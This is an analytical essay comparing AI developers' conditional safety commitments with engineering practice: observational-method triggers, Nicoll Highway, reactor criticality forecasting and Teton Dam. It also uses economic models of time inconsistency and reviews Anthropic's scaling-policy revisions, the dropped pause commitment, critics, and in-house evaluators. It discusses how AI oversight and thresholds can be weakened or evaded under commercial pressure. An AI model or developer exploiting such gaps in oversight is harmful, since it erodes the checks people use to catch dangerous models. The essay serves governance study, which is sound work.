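The new clause also requires engineers to prepare several complete designs, called design variants, which together cover all the foreseeable ways the ground could respond. They must check each variant against collapse and excessive movement. Each variant has its own threshold values, set below the limiting values with "an appropriate safety margin". The contingency plan must include ways to prevent immediate failure and instructions for choosing the variant that fits the ground they have found. The clause no longer contains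 the phrase "acceptable probability", but the separate check on every variant serves much of the same purpose.

An engineer who gets a bad reading under this clause switches to a design that someone has already checked. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 when it switched to safeguards it had already prepared. A developer that waits for the alert before designing its safeguards has none ready to switch to.

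Engineers can also set a threshold by probability. In research that Schweckendiek and Korff describe, the threshold is the reading at which the chance of failure equals the highest acceptable chance. Suppose that limit is 1 in 10,000. If a wall that has moved 30 mm has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing, and one that has moved 36 mm has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the threshold is 36 mm. This works like the probability rule for triggers met by expectation, except that engineers base the probability on an observation and can update it every day.

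### How much warning engineers need

On many sites, engineers sort readings into green, amber and red zones. *The Observational Method* (O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, 2026) explains that the distance between the red trigger and the red limit usually depends on how long the contingency measures take. Suppose a wall could move 2 mm a day in the worst credible ground, analysing a reading takes one day, and installing extra props takes five. The wall could move 12 mm before the props were in place, so engineers must set the trigger at least 12 mm below the limit. The safety margin for testing checkpoints is calculated in a similar way.

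Sometimes no trigger leaves engineers enough time to act. At Limehouse Basin in London, engineers considered using the observational method for a temporary wall of steel sheets. They couldn't do so safely, because a trial showed that the wall might fail within seven days, before they could carry out any contingency measure. For some of the tunnels at Heathrow's Terminal 5, the lining could have collapsed suddenly, and engineers had no good way to measure the stress that would have warned them. They did extra work to remove that danger and used the method for most of the basement construction instead.

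Three multi-storey car parks near another Heathrow tunnel are a more troubling case. Engineers expected them to react similarly to digging. Two had no significant damage, although the ground under them moved more than under the third. The third cracked quickly after movements of only 5 to 10 mm, because its stiff columns were rigidly joined to isolated foundations and the first floor. O'Brien and colleagues call it a far outlier. But a developer that judges a new model's safety by how its predecessors behaved also relies on resemblance, and has far fewer earlier models to examine than engineers have buildings.

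Monitoring may also measure the wrong property. Hardy and colleagues point out that when the ground is far from failure, its movements show how stiff it is but very little about how strong it is. Stiffness determines how far a wall bends, and strength determines whether the whole mass of soil gives way. Engineers still have to include a safety factor in their calculations for that kind of collapse, however many readings they have. Similarly, when an AI model is well short of a dangerous ability, its scores on easier tests may show that it is improving but not how close it is to that ability.

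Piles are columns that carry a building's weight into the ground, and engineers can measure their strength by loading a spare one until it fails. Under the UK's version of the first Eurocode 7, engineers divide the calculated resistance at a pile's base by 2.38 if they have done no tests, and by 1.8 if they have tested a spare pile to failure and also tested a pile that will be part of the building. A base with a calculated resistance of 2,380 kilonewtons therefore counts as 1,000 without tests and about 1,320 with them. A safety policy could reward better evidence in the same way, by allowing a smaller margin to developers that test more thoroughly. Testing to failure is harder to copy, because a spare pile can fail without hurting anyone, while a model deliberately made dangerous needs safeguards as soon as it exists.

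### Starting with the safer design

Peck's method starts from the most probable conditions, but engineers have since become more careful. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a more cautious starting point, partly because a project that starts with optimistic assumptions and has to add support halfway through usually costs more. They also found it hard to get engineers, building owners and contractors to agree on which conditions were most probable.

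In the version they prefer, called progressive modification, construction begins with a conservative design. At selected stages, the engineers review the readings with an independent checker. If the readings show that later stages will stay within the limits, the engineers can leave out some of the planned supports or combine steps. If the evidence is unclear, they keep the planned supports.

Most AI safety policies work in the opposite direction from engineering codes. The developer starts with its existing safeguards and strengthens them when a test shows danger. If a test misses something, a construction site that follows the codes keeps its extra props, while a model under an if-then commitment keeps its weaker protection. Anthropic's older rule, which required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, was closer to the engineers' practice.

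### Nicoll Highway

At about 3:30 p.m. on 20 April 2004, a pit for a new railway tunnel collapsed beside Nicoll Highway in Singapore. The pit was about 30 metres deep, with 3 metres left to dig. Four people died, and part of the highway fell in.

Concrete walls held back the soil, and steel struts across the pit held the walls apart. According to the Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), the designers overestimated the strength of the soil, and so underestimated the forces on the walls, and made the connections between the struts and the walls too weak. These errors, together with some departures from the design during construction, left the support system about half as strong as it should have been.

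The project had instruments, and readings that passed set "review levels" were supposed to lead to a review. At the section that collapsed, readings passed these levels repeatedly. The builder responded with back analysis, in which engineers adjust the soil properties in a computer model until it reproduces the measured movements, then recalculate what should happen next. Engineers do this to find out how safe a structure still is, but a model adjusted to fit large movements will also predict larger movements to come, which gives the builder grounds for raising the limits. The builder did two back analyses for this section and continued digging under higher limits.

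The inquiry found both analyses flawed, and all the experts agreed that work there should have stopped after the second one. The inquiry considered a back analysis "a treacherous contrivance" when it turns into curve fitting to justify continuing the work.

Such a limit may do little, as this invented example shows. Engineers set a limit of 100 mm on a wall's movement. Each time the wall reaches the limit, they refit their model and raise the limit by 40 percent, to 140 mm, then 196, then 274. If the wall fails at 250 mm, it will have passed three limits without anyone stopping work. Each revision may have seemed reasonable, because the refitted model matched every reading up to then.

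A reading above the limit can mean either that the soil is softer than expected but the structure is sound, or that the structure has begun to fail. Back analysis of the soil assumes the first explanation, so it can't rule out the second. AI companies have also revised thresholds as their models approached them, and they face the same ambiguity when a model passes an alert threshold that may have been too low.

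The monitoring was poor. The builder did not take daily readings of the wall's movement at key places during critical periods. The Committee of Inquiry's *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004), an interim report, adds that the main contractor and the Land Transport Authority both relied on a specialist subcontractor's readings of the loads on the struts, which were wrong. The struts made loud noises for six hours before the collapse.

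In this case the trigger was observable in time. The warnings began long before the collapse, and the digging could simply have been stopped, but nobody with the power to order this did so. The inquiry concluded that a stop-work order must be "an exercisable and realistic option" and that builders have to balance production pressure with precautions.

The division of responsibility made stopping work harder. The Land Transport Authority owned the project, supervised it and acted as its building control unit. One of its staff was both project director and the person legally responsible for supervising the structural work. According to ISSMGE, the international society for ground engineering, the Building Control Act did not cover temporary walls at the time. After the collapse, the authority began hiring independent engineers to check temporary works and took over from the builders the job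 of appointing instrument contractors. It also required site staff to report any reading above a trigger immediately to a committee that included senior staff. Singapore later introduced a framework for using the observational method in deep pits, under which an independent checker and the government approve both the cautious design and the more optimistic one before work begins.

### Forecasting when a reactor will go critical

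A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The number k is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous generation. If k is below 1, the chain dies out. At 1, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is called critical. If k rises far enough above 1, power grows too fast for anyone to control. Operators loading a new core can't be sure exactly how much fuel will bring k to 1, and they want to avoid reaching that point unintentionally.

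They can measure how close they are because even a reactor well below criticality multiplies neutrons. Suppose a small source in the core supplies S neutrons. These produce kS neutrons in the next generation, k²S in the one after, and so on. The total is

S(1 + k + k² + …) = S/(1 − k)

The core therefore multiplies the source by

M = 1/(1 − k)

As k approaches 1, M grows without limit, so operators plot 1/M instead. It equals 1 − k, so it falls to zero exactly when the reactor goes critical. Operators don't need to know the strength of the source, because the starting count rate on a neutron detector divided by the current count rate reaches zero at the same point.

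Suppose 1/M is 0.5 with 20 fuel elements in the core and 0.25 with 30. Ten elements lowered it by 0.25, so another ten should bring it to zero, and the reactor should go critical at 40 elements. At 30 elements k is only 0.75, so the operators can make this forecast while the reactor is still well below critical.

They don't then add nine elements at once. BME, the technical university in Budapest, instructs students in its reactor laboratory to add only a small fraction of the predicted fuel after each forecast, then measure again (BME 2020). A worked example in *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, shows why. The operator in the example raises k by withdrawing a neutron-absorbing control rod. The last column is the forecast that a straight line through the two latest readings would give.

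| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Neutron counts per second | 1/M | Forecast of criticality (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | none yet |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.3 |

The reactor goes critical at about 13 inches. The first forecast, 22 inches, is dangerously high. An operator who trusted it and withdrew the rod to 20 inches would have gone well past criticality. One who went only halfway to the forecast would have stopped at 12 inches, just short of criticality. The forecasts barely change after the second step.

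Operators also have to wait between steps for the number of neutrons to settle. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, from the same handbook, notes that this typically takes a minute or two, and longer close to criticality. An operator who reads the detector too early will see too few neutrons and think criticality is further away than it is, so operators have to work more slowly as they approach it.

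Commercial operators use the same plot as a warning. According to the reference page *1/M Plot*, operators of all pressurised water reactors, the most common type, monitor it while loading fuel so that they can stop if the core approaches criticality unexpectedly.

### Why this extrapolation deserves more trust

A developer extrapolating a scaling law also extends a curve through safe measurements towards a point it hasn't reached, but it chooses the form of the curve because that form fitted earlier models. Reactor operators know the form before they take a reading, because the formula follows from counting neutrons. They also know where the line has to end, since 1/M is zero at criticality in every reactor. A developer has to estimate which test score corresponds to real danger.

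The signal also gets stronger near the limit. In another of the handbook's examples, the count rate rises from 42 to 83 per second when the operator halves the distance to criticality. Tests for dangerous abilities can give little warning by comparison, since scores may stay at zero until models are almost large enough to have the ability.

The plot is straight only if each fuel element or inch of rod adds the same amount to k. A badly placed detector can also bend the plot by counting mostly neutrons that come directly from the source. Operators therefore take small steps and redraw the line after each one, which is practical because each reading takes minutes and costs almost nothing.

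Enrico Fermi's team used this method for the first reactor, which they built in 1942 under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. They stacked graphite blocks and uranium in layers, measured the neutrons as the pile grew, and extrapolated to predict that it could go critical at the 57th layer. They finished that layer on the night of 1 December with the control rods in place.

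The next day George Weil, a physicist on the team, withdrew the last rod a little at a time. At each step Fermi predicted where the neutron count would level off, and checked the prediction before allowing the next step. In mid-afternoon the count kept rising, as Fermi had predicted. By then the team had tested the theory many times on steps where an error would have done no harm.

The Chicago team had also prepared for being wrong. One safety rod would drop automatically if the neutron count went too high. A man with an axe stood ready to cut the rope holding another, and three more men stood above the pile, ready to flood it with a liquid that absorbs neutrons. A small share of the neutrons in a chain reaction appear seconds or even a minute late, which slows the rise in power when k is only slightly above 1. The neutron count in Chicago doubled about every two minutes, which left plenty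 of time to put a rod back.

The team could therefore cross the line on purpose and come back, which a developer can't do just by stopping a training run.

### Tests before service

Another way to write the clause is to require people to check everything they can while the system is still harmless. Under section 52.103(g) of the US nuclear regulations, a company with a combined licence to build and operate a reactor can't load fuel or otherwise operate the reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that the acceptance criteria in the licence have been met. For Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the commission made this finding in August 2022, the company loaded fuel in October, and the reactor went critical in March 2023.

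The criteria cover equipment such as pumps, welds and control systems, which inspectors can check before the operator loads any fuel. These checks can't show how the loaded core will behave, so the operator tests that afterwards, starting at low power. An AI regulator could likewise separate what can be checked before training from what can't. Before training, inspectors could check that the developer has working security, can shut down the run, and has testers ready, and a developer could fail on any of these.

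Engineers also test boilers and other pressure vessels before use, usually by filling them with water and raising the pressure well above their working level. A common American rule is 1.3 times the maximum working pressure, adjusted for temperature. They use water because it hardly compresses and so stores little energy, which means a faulty vessel will usually just leak or split. A faulty vessel full of compressed air may explode, because at 100 times atmospheric pressure air can release roughly 800 times as much energy as the same volume of water.

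In a pressure test, water puts the same stress on the vessel's metal as gas or steam would, but without most of the danger. AI testers make a similar substitution when they have beginners work with a harmless pathogen. Their substitute is less exact than water, and it makes only the test safe. The vessel is harmless once engineers drain it, but a model that can help with the harmless pathogen can also help with a dangerous one.

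### Filling a dam for the first time

Only a full reservoir can put the full load on a large dam, so engineers have to use the first filling as the test. They normally raise the water slowly, look for leaks as it rises, and keep an outlet ready so they can hold the water at a safe level or lower it.

Teton Dam, an earth dam about 300 feet high in Idaho, failed during its first filling in 1976. The US Bureau of Reclamation had planned to let the water rise no more than one foot a day. In March, with heavy snow about to melt, the Bureau raised the limit to two feet a day. In May the water rose as much as four feet on some days.

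By then the limit hardly mattered, because the main outlet was unfinished and the smaller one couldn't carry away the spring meltwater. The operators therefore couldn't control how fast the reservoir filled. On the morning of 5 June, workers saw muddy water coming out of the dam. They sent bulldozers to push material into the growing hole, and the bulldozers fell in. The dam broke just before noon, and eleven people died in the flood.

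Slower filling might not have saved the dam. A weakness in its design let water erode it from inside, which would probably have happened eventually at any filling rate. Even a finished outlet could have released only a small part of the reservoir in the few hours between the muddy leak and the break. But with a working outlet, the operators could have kept the water lower in the preceding weeks and perhaps found the leak when there was less water behind the dam. The bureau had a limit and people watching the dam, but it started the test without a working outlet to stop the filling.

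### Which of these conditions AI training meets

These rules differ in detail, but they make similar demands on people who start something before they know whether it is safe.

| Condition | In engineering | In AI training in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits fixed in advance | Engineers set acceptable movement before they dig | Partly met: many policies have thresholds, but some are vague and companies can change them |
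| A signal before the danger | Wall movement, neutron counts | Met for some abilities at best |
| Results in time to act | Engineers match the speed of readings to the speed of failure | Met by quick automated tests, but often not by thorough studies |
| A response that works | Extra props, control rods, reservoir outlets | Partly met: developers can stop a run, but the weights remain |
| No sudden failure | Engineers may not use the observational method if failure could come without warning | Unknown |
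| An outsider's approval | Independent checkers, the nuclear regulator | Not generally met: outside evaluators can examine some companies' models but can't stop a run |

Developers do best on the ability to stop. They can halt a training run within minutes, and the unfinished model doesn't become more capable in storage. By contrast, a half-dug pit still needs its props, and water keeps flowing into a half-filled reservoir. If a developer also had security strong enough to protect whatever the run might produce, stopping would be nearly as good a response as reinserting a control rod. The developer can build and test that security before the run starts.

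Developers can improve several of the others by spending money. They can write clearer limits, hire more testers, pause during slow tests and give an outsider the power to stop a run. But more money won't necessarily get them a reliable signal of every dangerous ability, or assurance that the ability will appear gradually. Both depend on how abilities develop in large models, and researchers don't yet understand that well enough to write an equivalent of M = 1/(1 − k).

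Under the new Eurocode clause, engineers who can't detect a failure as it begins may not use the observational method. They can still build, but only by another method, such as designing from the start for ground about as bad as they could plausibly meet. A developer following the same rule would assume that the finished model will be as capable as the upper end of its forecast, and would have the safeguards for such a model working before training began. It would sometimes put in safeguards it didn't need, as builders do when the ground turns out to be good.

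## Keeping the commitment once the fact is known

A developer that has its safeguards working before training begins has little left to decide when the test results arrive. Under most policies, however, the developer only promises to pause, delay a release or add protection if tests find a dangerous ability. By then, it has already paid for the model and has to decide again whether to keep its promise at the point when keeping it costs the most.

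### What a developer gains by breaking its promise

Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that could help a novice make a weapon until better safeguards are ready. It spends 80 on training a model, then finds in tests that the model has this ability. Releasing the model now would bring in 150, and delaying it would lose 60 of that. Release would also do harm, of which the developer would bear 40 through lawsuits and lost customers. Releasing now is therefore worth 150 − 40 = 110 to the developer, and delaying is worth 150 − 60 = 90. The 80 is already spent, so it doesn't affect the choice. The developer will release the model now unless breaking the promise costs it more than 20.

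If release causes 400 in total harm, it is a very bad choice for society, but the developer bears only 40 of that.

If the developer thought there was a 10 percent chance of finding the ability when it made the promise, the expected cost of keeping the promise was only 2. The goodwill of customers, staff and regulators may well have been worth more than that. Once the test finds the ability, the cost is 20, and the developer has already enjoyed much of the goodwill. Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that looks best at the start is not the one the planner wants to follow later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

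A promise never to have such a model is harder to keep when the developer can learn only after training that the model is dangerous. If it could learn this before training, breaking the promise would gain it 150 − 40 − 80 = 30. After training, keeping the promise means deleting a model worth 110. A penalty of 50 would therefore prevent the breach before training but not after it.

Competition also increases the penalty needed to make a developer keep its promise. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a delay might lose the developer 100 instead of 60, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 60 to prevent the release.

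A developer can also rewrite the promise. Suppose an open breach would do the developer 30 units of harm, criticism of a rewritten policy would do 10, and delay would do something in between. The developer would then prefer rewriting the promise to delaying, and delaying to breaking the promise openly.

### A tipping point that nobody can see

The economists Louise Guillouet and David Martimort have studied a related problem in environmental policy, where people can cross a dangerous threshold without noticing. In their model, a decision-maker chooses at every moment how much of a risky activity to carry out. An amount x brings a benefit of

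ζx − x²/2

The immediate benefit is largest when activity x equals ζ, so someone who ignored the future would always choose ζ. Past activity adds up to a stock that never shrinks. Once the stock passes a tipping point somewhere along the scale, a catastrophe, which would end all further benefits, becomes permanently more likely. In AI development, the activity could be training, the stock could be effective compute, and the tipping point could be a dangerous ability.

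*Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020) compares what happens under different assumptions about what the decision-maker knows. If the decision-maker knows where the tipping point is, the best plan keeps activity below ζ and reduces it as the stock approaches that point. After the crossing, activity jumps to ζ, because further activity adds no risk in this model.

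In the second case, nobody knows where the tipping point is, but the decision-maker notices at once when the stock passes it. Until then, the decision-maker needs to know only the current stock. The best plan at the start remains the best at every later date, so nobody is tempted to abandon it. A legal cap on activity would only postpone benefits.

In the third case, the difficult one, the crossing stays hidden, and the decision-maker knows only the size of the stock and that no catastrophe has happened yet. In the 2020 version, the decision-maker judges from the stock alone how likely it is that the crossing has already happened. As the stock grows, the future looks less certain and present benefits look more attractive, so a decision-maker who planned to hold back later prefers to do more when the time comes.

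To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the ordinary discount rate is 2 percent a year, a crossing adds a risk of catastrophe of about 10 percent a year, and no crossing will happen later if it hasn't happened already. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the crossing has happened values a benefit ten years away at 77 percent of what it would be worth today. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent values it at 56 percent, and so has less reason to make sacrifices for it.

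A fixed cap on activity in the early years can then help. It is crude because it doesn't adjust to what people learn while it applies. Martimort and Guillouet proved that the cap is worthwhile when activity would otherwise start high and then decline. This happens when the tipping point is unlikely to be near the start, so people feel safe and do too much at first.

### What the 2026 versions changed

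The decision-maker in the 2020 version overlooks some evidence. If the tipping point is behind you and the risk is 10 percent a year, you will probably have a catastrophe within a decade or so. Surviving that long is a reason to think that you haven't crossed it. Let q be the initial probability that the tipping point is already behind you, and Δ the extra risk per year. After t years without a catastrophe, the probability is

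q(t) = qe^(−Δt) / (1 − q + qe^(−Δt))

If q is 50 percent and Δ is 0.1, ten quiet years bring the probability down to 27 percent.

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) adds this belief to the model alongside the stock. Two paths can lead to the same stock but justify different beliefs. Survival is reassuring if most of the activity took place long ago, but it is almost no evidence of safety if most of it took place last month. A decision-maker who tracks both the stock and the belief can work out the best plan and has no reason to depart from it later. Someone who follows a simpler rule based on the stock alone still has to commit to it.

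So hidden crossings don't by themselves make a careful decision-maker abandon a plan. The problem arises when people discard what was learned in earlier years. Guillouet and Martimort's (2026) companion paper, *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, replaces the single decision-maker with a series of officials who each serve briefly. Every new official starts with the same fixed belief and ignores the evidence from having survived so far.

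Officials who are too sure that the tipping point is behind them do too much, because they think there is little left to protect. An early cap can correct this, at least when the furthest place the tipping point could be is either close or very distant. The best cap is

cap = free choice − s(p − q)/(1 − p)

Here p is the officials' probability that the crossing has already happened, q is a better-informed planner's probability, and s is how fast extra activity erodes the value of possibly still being safe. If p and q are equal, the cap changes nothing. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.2, the cap is 0.6 times s below the level the officials would choose themselves. If the officials are too optimistic, so that p is below q, they do too little, and the same formula gives a minimum level of activity instead of a cap.

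A company can lose its memory in the same way when managers leave or a new version of a policy starts from a fresh assessment. But several of the assumptions fit AI badly. The papers assume that nobody can undo a crossing, but a developer can delete an AI model. Training the model further after it has become dangerous can also make it more dangerous. Finally, the decision-maker in the theoretical model bears all the harm, while the developer in the release example bears a tenth of it, so the developer would be tempted to break its promise even if it remembered everything and reasoned perfectly.

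### Duties that begin with the discovery

Some policies set out what happens if the developer learns too late that a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had three steps for a model that required ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready.

The first was interim measures, which had to give the same level of assurance as the full safeguards but could be quicker or simpler. For a model already in use, Anthropic might block certain answers, switch to a weaker model for certain subjects or make its automatic monitoring more sensitive. To prevent theft, it might move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else.

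If interim measures weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and replace it with one below the threshold. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would delete them. The company expected to need to do this only rarely.

In the third step, Anthropic would not train another model as capable as the one it couldn't yet protect. It would compare the two during pretraining and pause if the new one reached the same effective compute, until the ASL-3 security measures were in place and it had established that they were sufficient. Although Anthropic had learned about the first model's capabilities late, it could use that model's effective compute as a threshold to check during the next run. But effective compute measured the pretrained model, so the comparison could miss a smaller model that better post-training had made just as dangerous.

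Anthropic promised to carry out these duties "promptly" but set no fixed deadline, whereas American drug rules give a sponsor five working days to end a trial that it finds unreasonably dangerous. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would decide whether interim measures were good enough, when the alternative was deleting a model the company had just paid for. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, about their plan, but didn't need approval from either.

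How much such duties can achieve depends on the harm.

| Harm | What the developer can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model through the company's service | Block answers or withdraw the model | Advice the model has already given |
| Thieves copy the weights | Isolate or delete the weights | A theft that has already happened |
| People misuse weights that the company has published | Very little | Copies that others have downloaded |
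| The model speeds up the company's own research | Stop using it internally | Methods it has already helped to find |
| The next model is more dangerous | Pause its training | Training done before the pause |

Withdrawal works well for a service that runs on the company's own computers, because every user loses access at once. Deletion works only if no one has already stolen the model, and the company may never notice a theft. A pause is most useful for the next model, which is still incomplete.

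The halting clauses in other companies' policies and in the European Code of Practice have the same limits. Halting under such a clause does not make the current model less dangerous, so the developer also has to decide what to do with the weights.

### Rewritten thresholds

A company that approaches a threshold can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of every change since 2023, so its revisions are unusually easy to follow.

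| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically, only more testing and faster preparation |
| March 2025 | The threshold for automated AI research becomes two thresholds, and Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, or any insiders working for a state |
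| April 2026 | Anthropic changes how it decides whether it has met the threshold for automated research |
| May 2026 | The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons changes |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research changes again |

The reasons for these changes vary. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that the replication ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. It wrote that it had chosen this threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. Rules for technology that doesn't exist yet will be partly wrong, and a company that could never correct them would waste effort on the wrong dangers.

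The May 2025 change is harder to judge because it narrowed the requirement just as Anthropic had to meet it, in the month the company first activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. This may be right, but the timing means an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or making the requirement easier to meet. Similarly, outsiders couldn't have told whether the builders at Nicoll Highway had good grounds for raising their review levels.

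The threshold for automated research has moved the furthest. In May 2025, a model reached the lower of its two levels if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Under the 2026 policy, the threshold is met if models could replace the company's entire research staff, or if progress accelerates dramatically. A separate threshold for misaligned models now covers some of the dangers that the lower level was meant to address. In the July change, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

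One remedy for drifting thresholds is a retroactive if-then commitment. A developer asks what triggers a careful person would have written a few years earlier, and applies the safeguards now if its models already meet those triggers. This would counter the habit of treating each new ability as ordinary once models have it. It would also bring back old mistakes. For example, Anthropic would have had to activate ASL-3 for replication abilities that it no longer considered dangerous enough to need it. A milder version would keep the old threshold in force until someone outside the company agreed it was mistaken.

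### Version 3.0

The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Under earlier versions, the company was to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

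Three things replaced the pause, including a published roadmap of safety goals and the regular risk reports. One goal in the roadmap is to keep centralised records of all important AI development work. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. It will try to avoid lowering a goal just because it can't meet it. In the risk reports, the company explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

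The third was a set of commitments that depend on competitors. In these commitments, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
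| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay as needed until it at least matches their overall protection |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The duties to delay don't cover what may well be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and a single careless competitor is enough to release it from the second promise. The facts about competitors are also mostly hidden from Anthropic, which expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to be sure which situation applies. These gaps have mattered more since November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the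 automated-research threshold.

Anthropic may still pause in other situations, and says it would strongly consider doing so. If it goes ahead with a model partly because competitors are creating similar risks anyway, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. A company that had dropped its promise would have no such procedure, but the procedure doesn't prevent Anthropic from going ahead.

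### The company's reasons

Anthropic argued that risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

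This argument depends on how much a careful company improves the others. Suppose three developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fourth, more careful one has a 0.5 percent chance, for a total of about 3.5 percent. If the careful one stops and the others' risks stay the same, the total falls to about 3 percent. Stopping would fail to reduce the total only if it made each of the others at least a sixth more dangerous, which could happen if they rely on the careful company's research or copy its safeguards. The policy gives no estimate of this effect.

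In its announcement, Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Test results had been too ambiguous to persuade governments to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve, and it cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security against state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

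Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, led the work on the new version. In a personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the main goals were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause had never been one of them. METR's original description of these policies included an escape clause. A company could continue if its competitors' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, as long as it openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe.

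Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked when its demands were difficult but possible. It led many parts of the company to cooperate on keeping models from helping with weapons, which they probably wouldn't have done otherwise. But the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next level within two years, and people generally understood that level to require protection against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions that would have much the same effect.

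A rule that requires a company to stop for years if it finds a dangerous ability can also distort the tests, because everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model doesn't quite have it. Karnofsky reports such pressure on the company's risk assessments. The pressure is stronger when the test comes late, because the people interpreting an ambiguous result know that the company has already paid for the model. Removing the pause relieves the pressure, but does so by making the finding matter less.

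### The critics and the replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In Habryka's view, a company hasn't committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. He thought a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders considered it a good idea, and that Anthropic should have stated this openly in the policy from the start.

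In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that the company had broken promises that many people had based important decisions on. Other critics accepted that a new kind of policy would need revision, but thought that adjusting safeguards was very different from removing the pause. Some also questioned the idea of a careful company that must keep up with careless ones, since it would no longer be especially careful if it moved as fast as they do.

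The dispute grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Karnofsky answered some of these points in advance. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In later exchanges, he asked critics for more specific evidence of who had promised what, and doubted that any leading company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy.

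The written record supports the critics' account of what the policy promised. Anthropic called the 2023 policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the 2023 policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time.

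Karnofsky has a stronger case on whether the promise could have lasted. In the release example, a rival's progress raises the loss from keeping a promise from 20 to 60, and a company would lose far more than that from a pause lasting years. But Anthropic removed the commitment to pause because of what it expected competitors to do, before the situation described in the escape clause had arisen. It could have kept the commitment and waited to invoke the clause. Invoking it would have forced Anthropic to state publicly that it was continuing although this was unsafe.

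### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can increase a developer's expected loss from breaking its promise by making a breach easier to detect. Suppose a developer would gain 20 by releasing a model in breach of its promise, but lose 30 if people found out. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, the expected loss is 15, so the developer is better off breaking its promise. If evaluators working inside the company raise that chance to 90 percent, the expected loss is 27, and the developer is better off keeping it.

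In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, under which it can also ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators who are present during training can also shorten the time between a bad result and a response, because they don't have to wait for the company's report. The regular external review of risk reports is slower. Anthropic sends reviewers a report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days, so reviewers may publish their criticism after the company has acted. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

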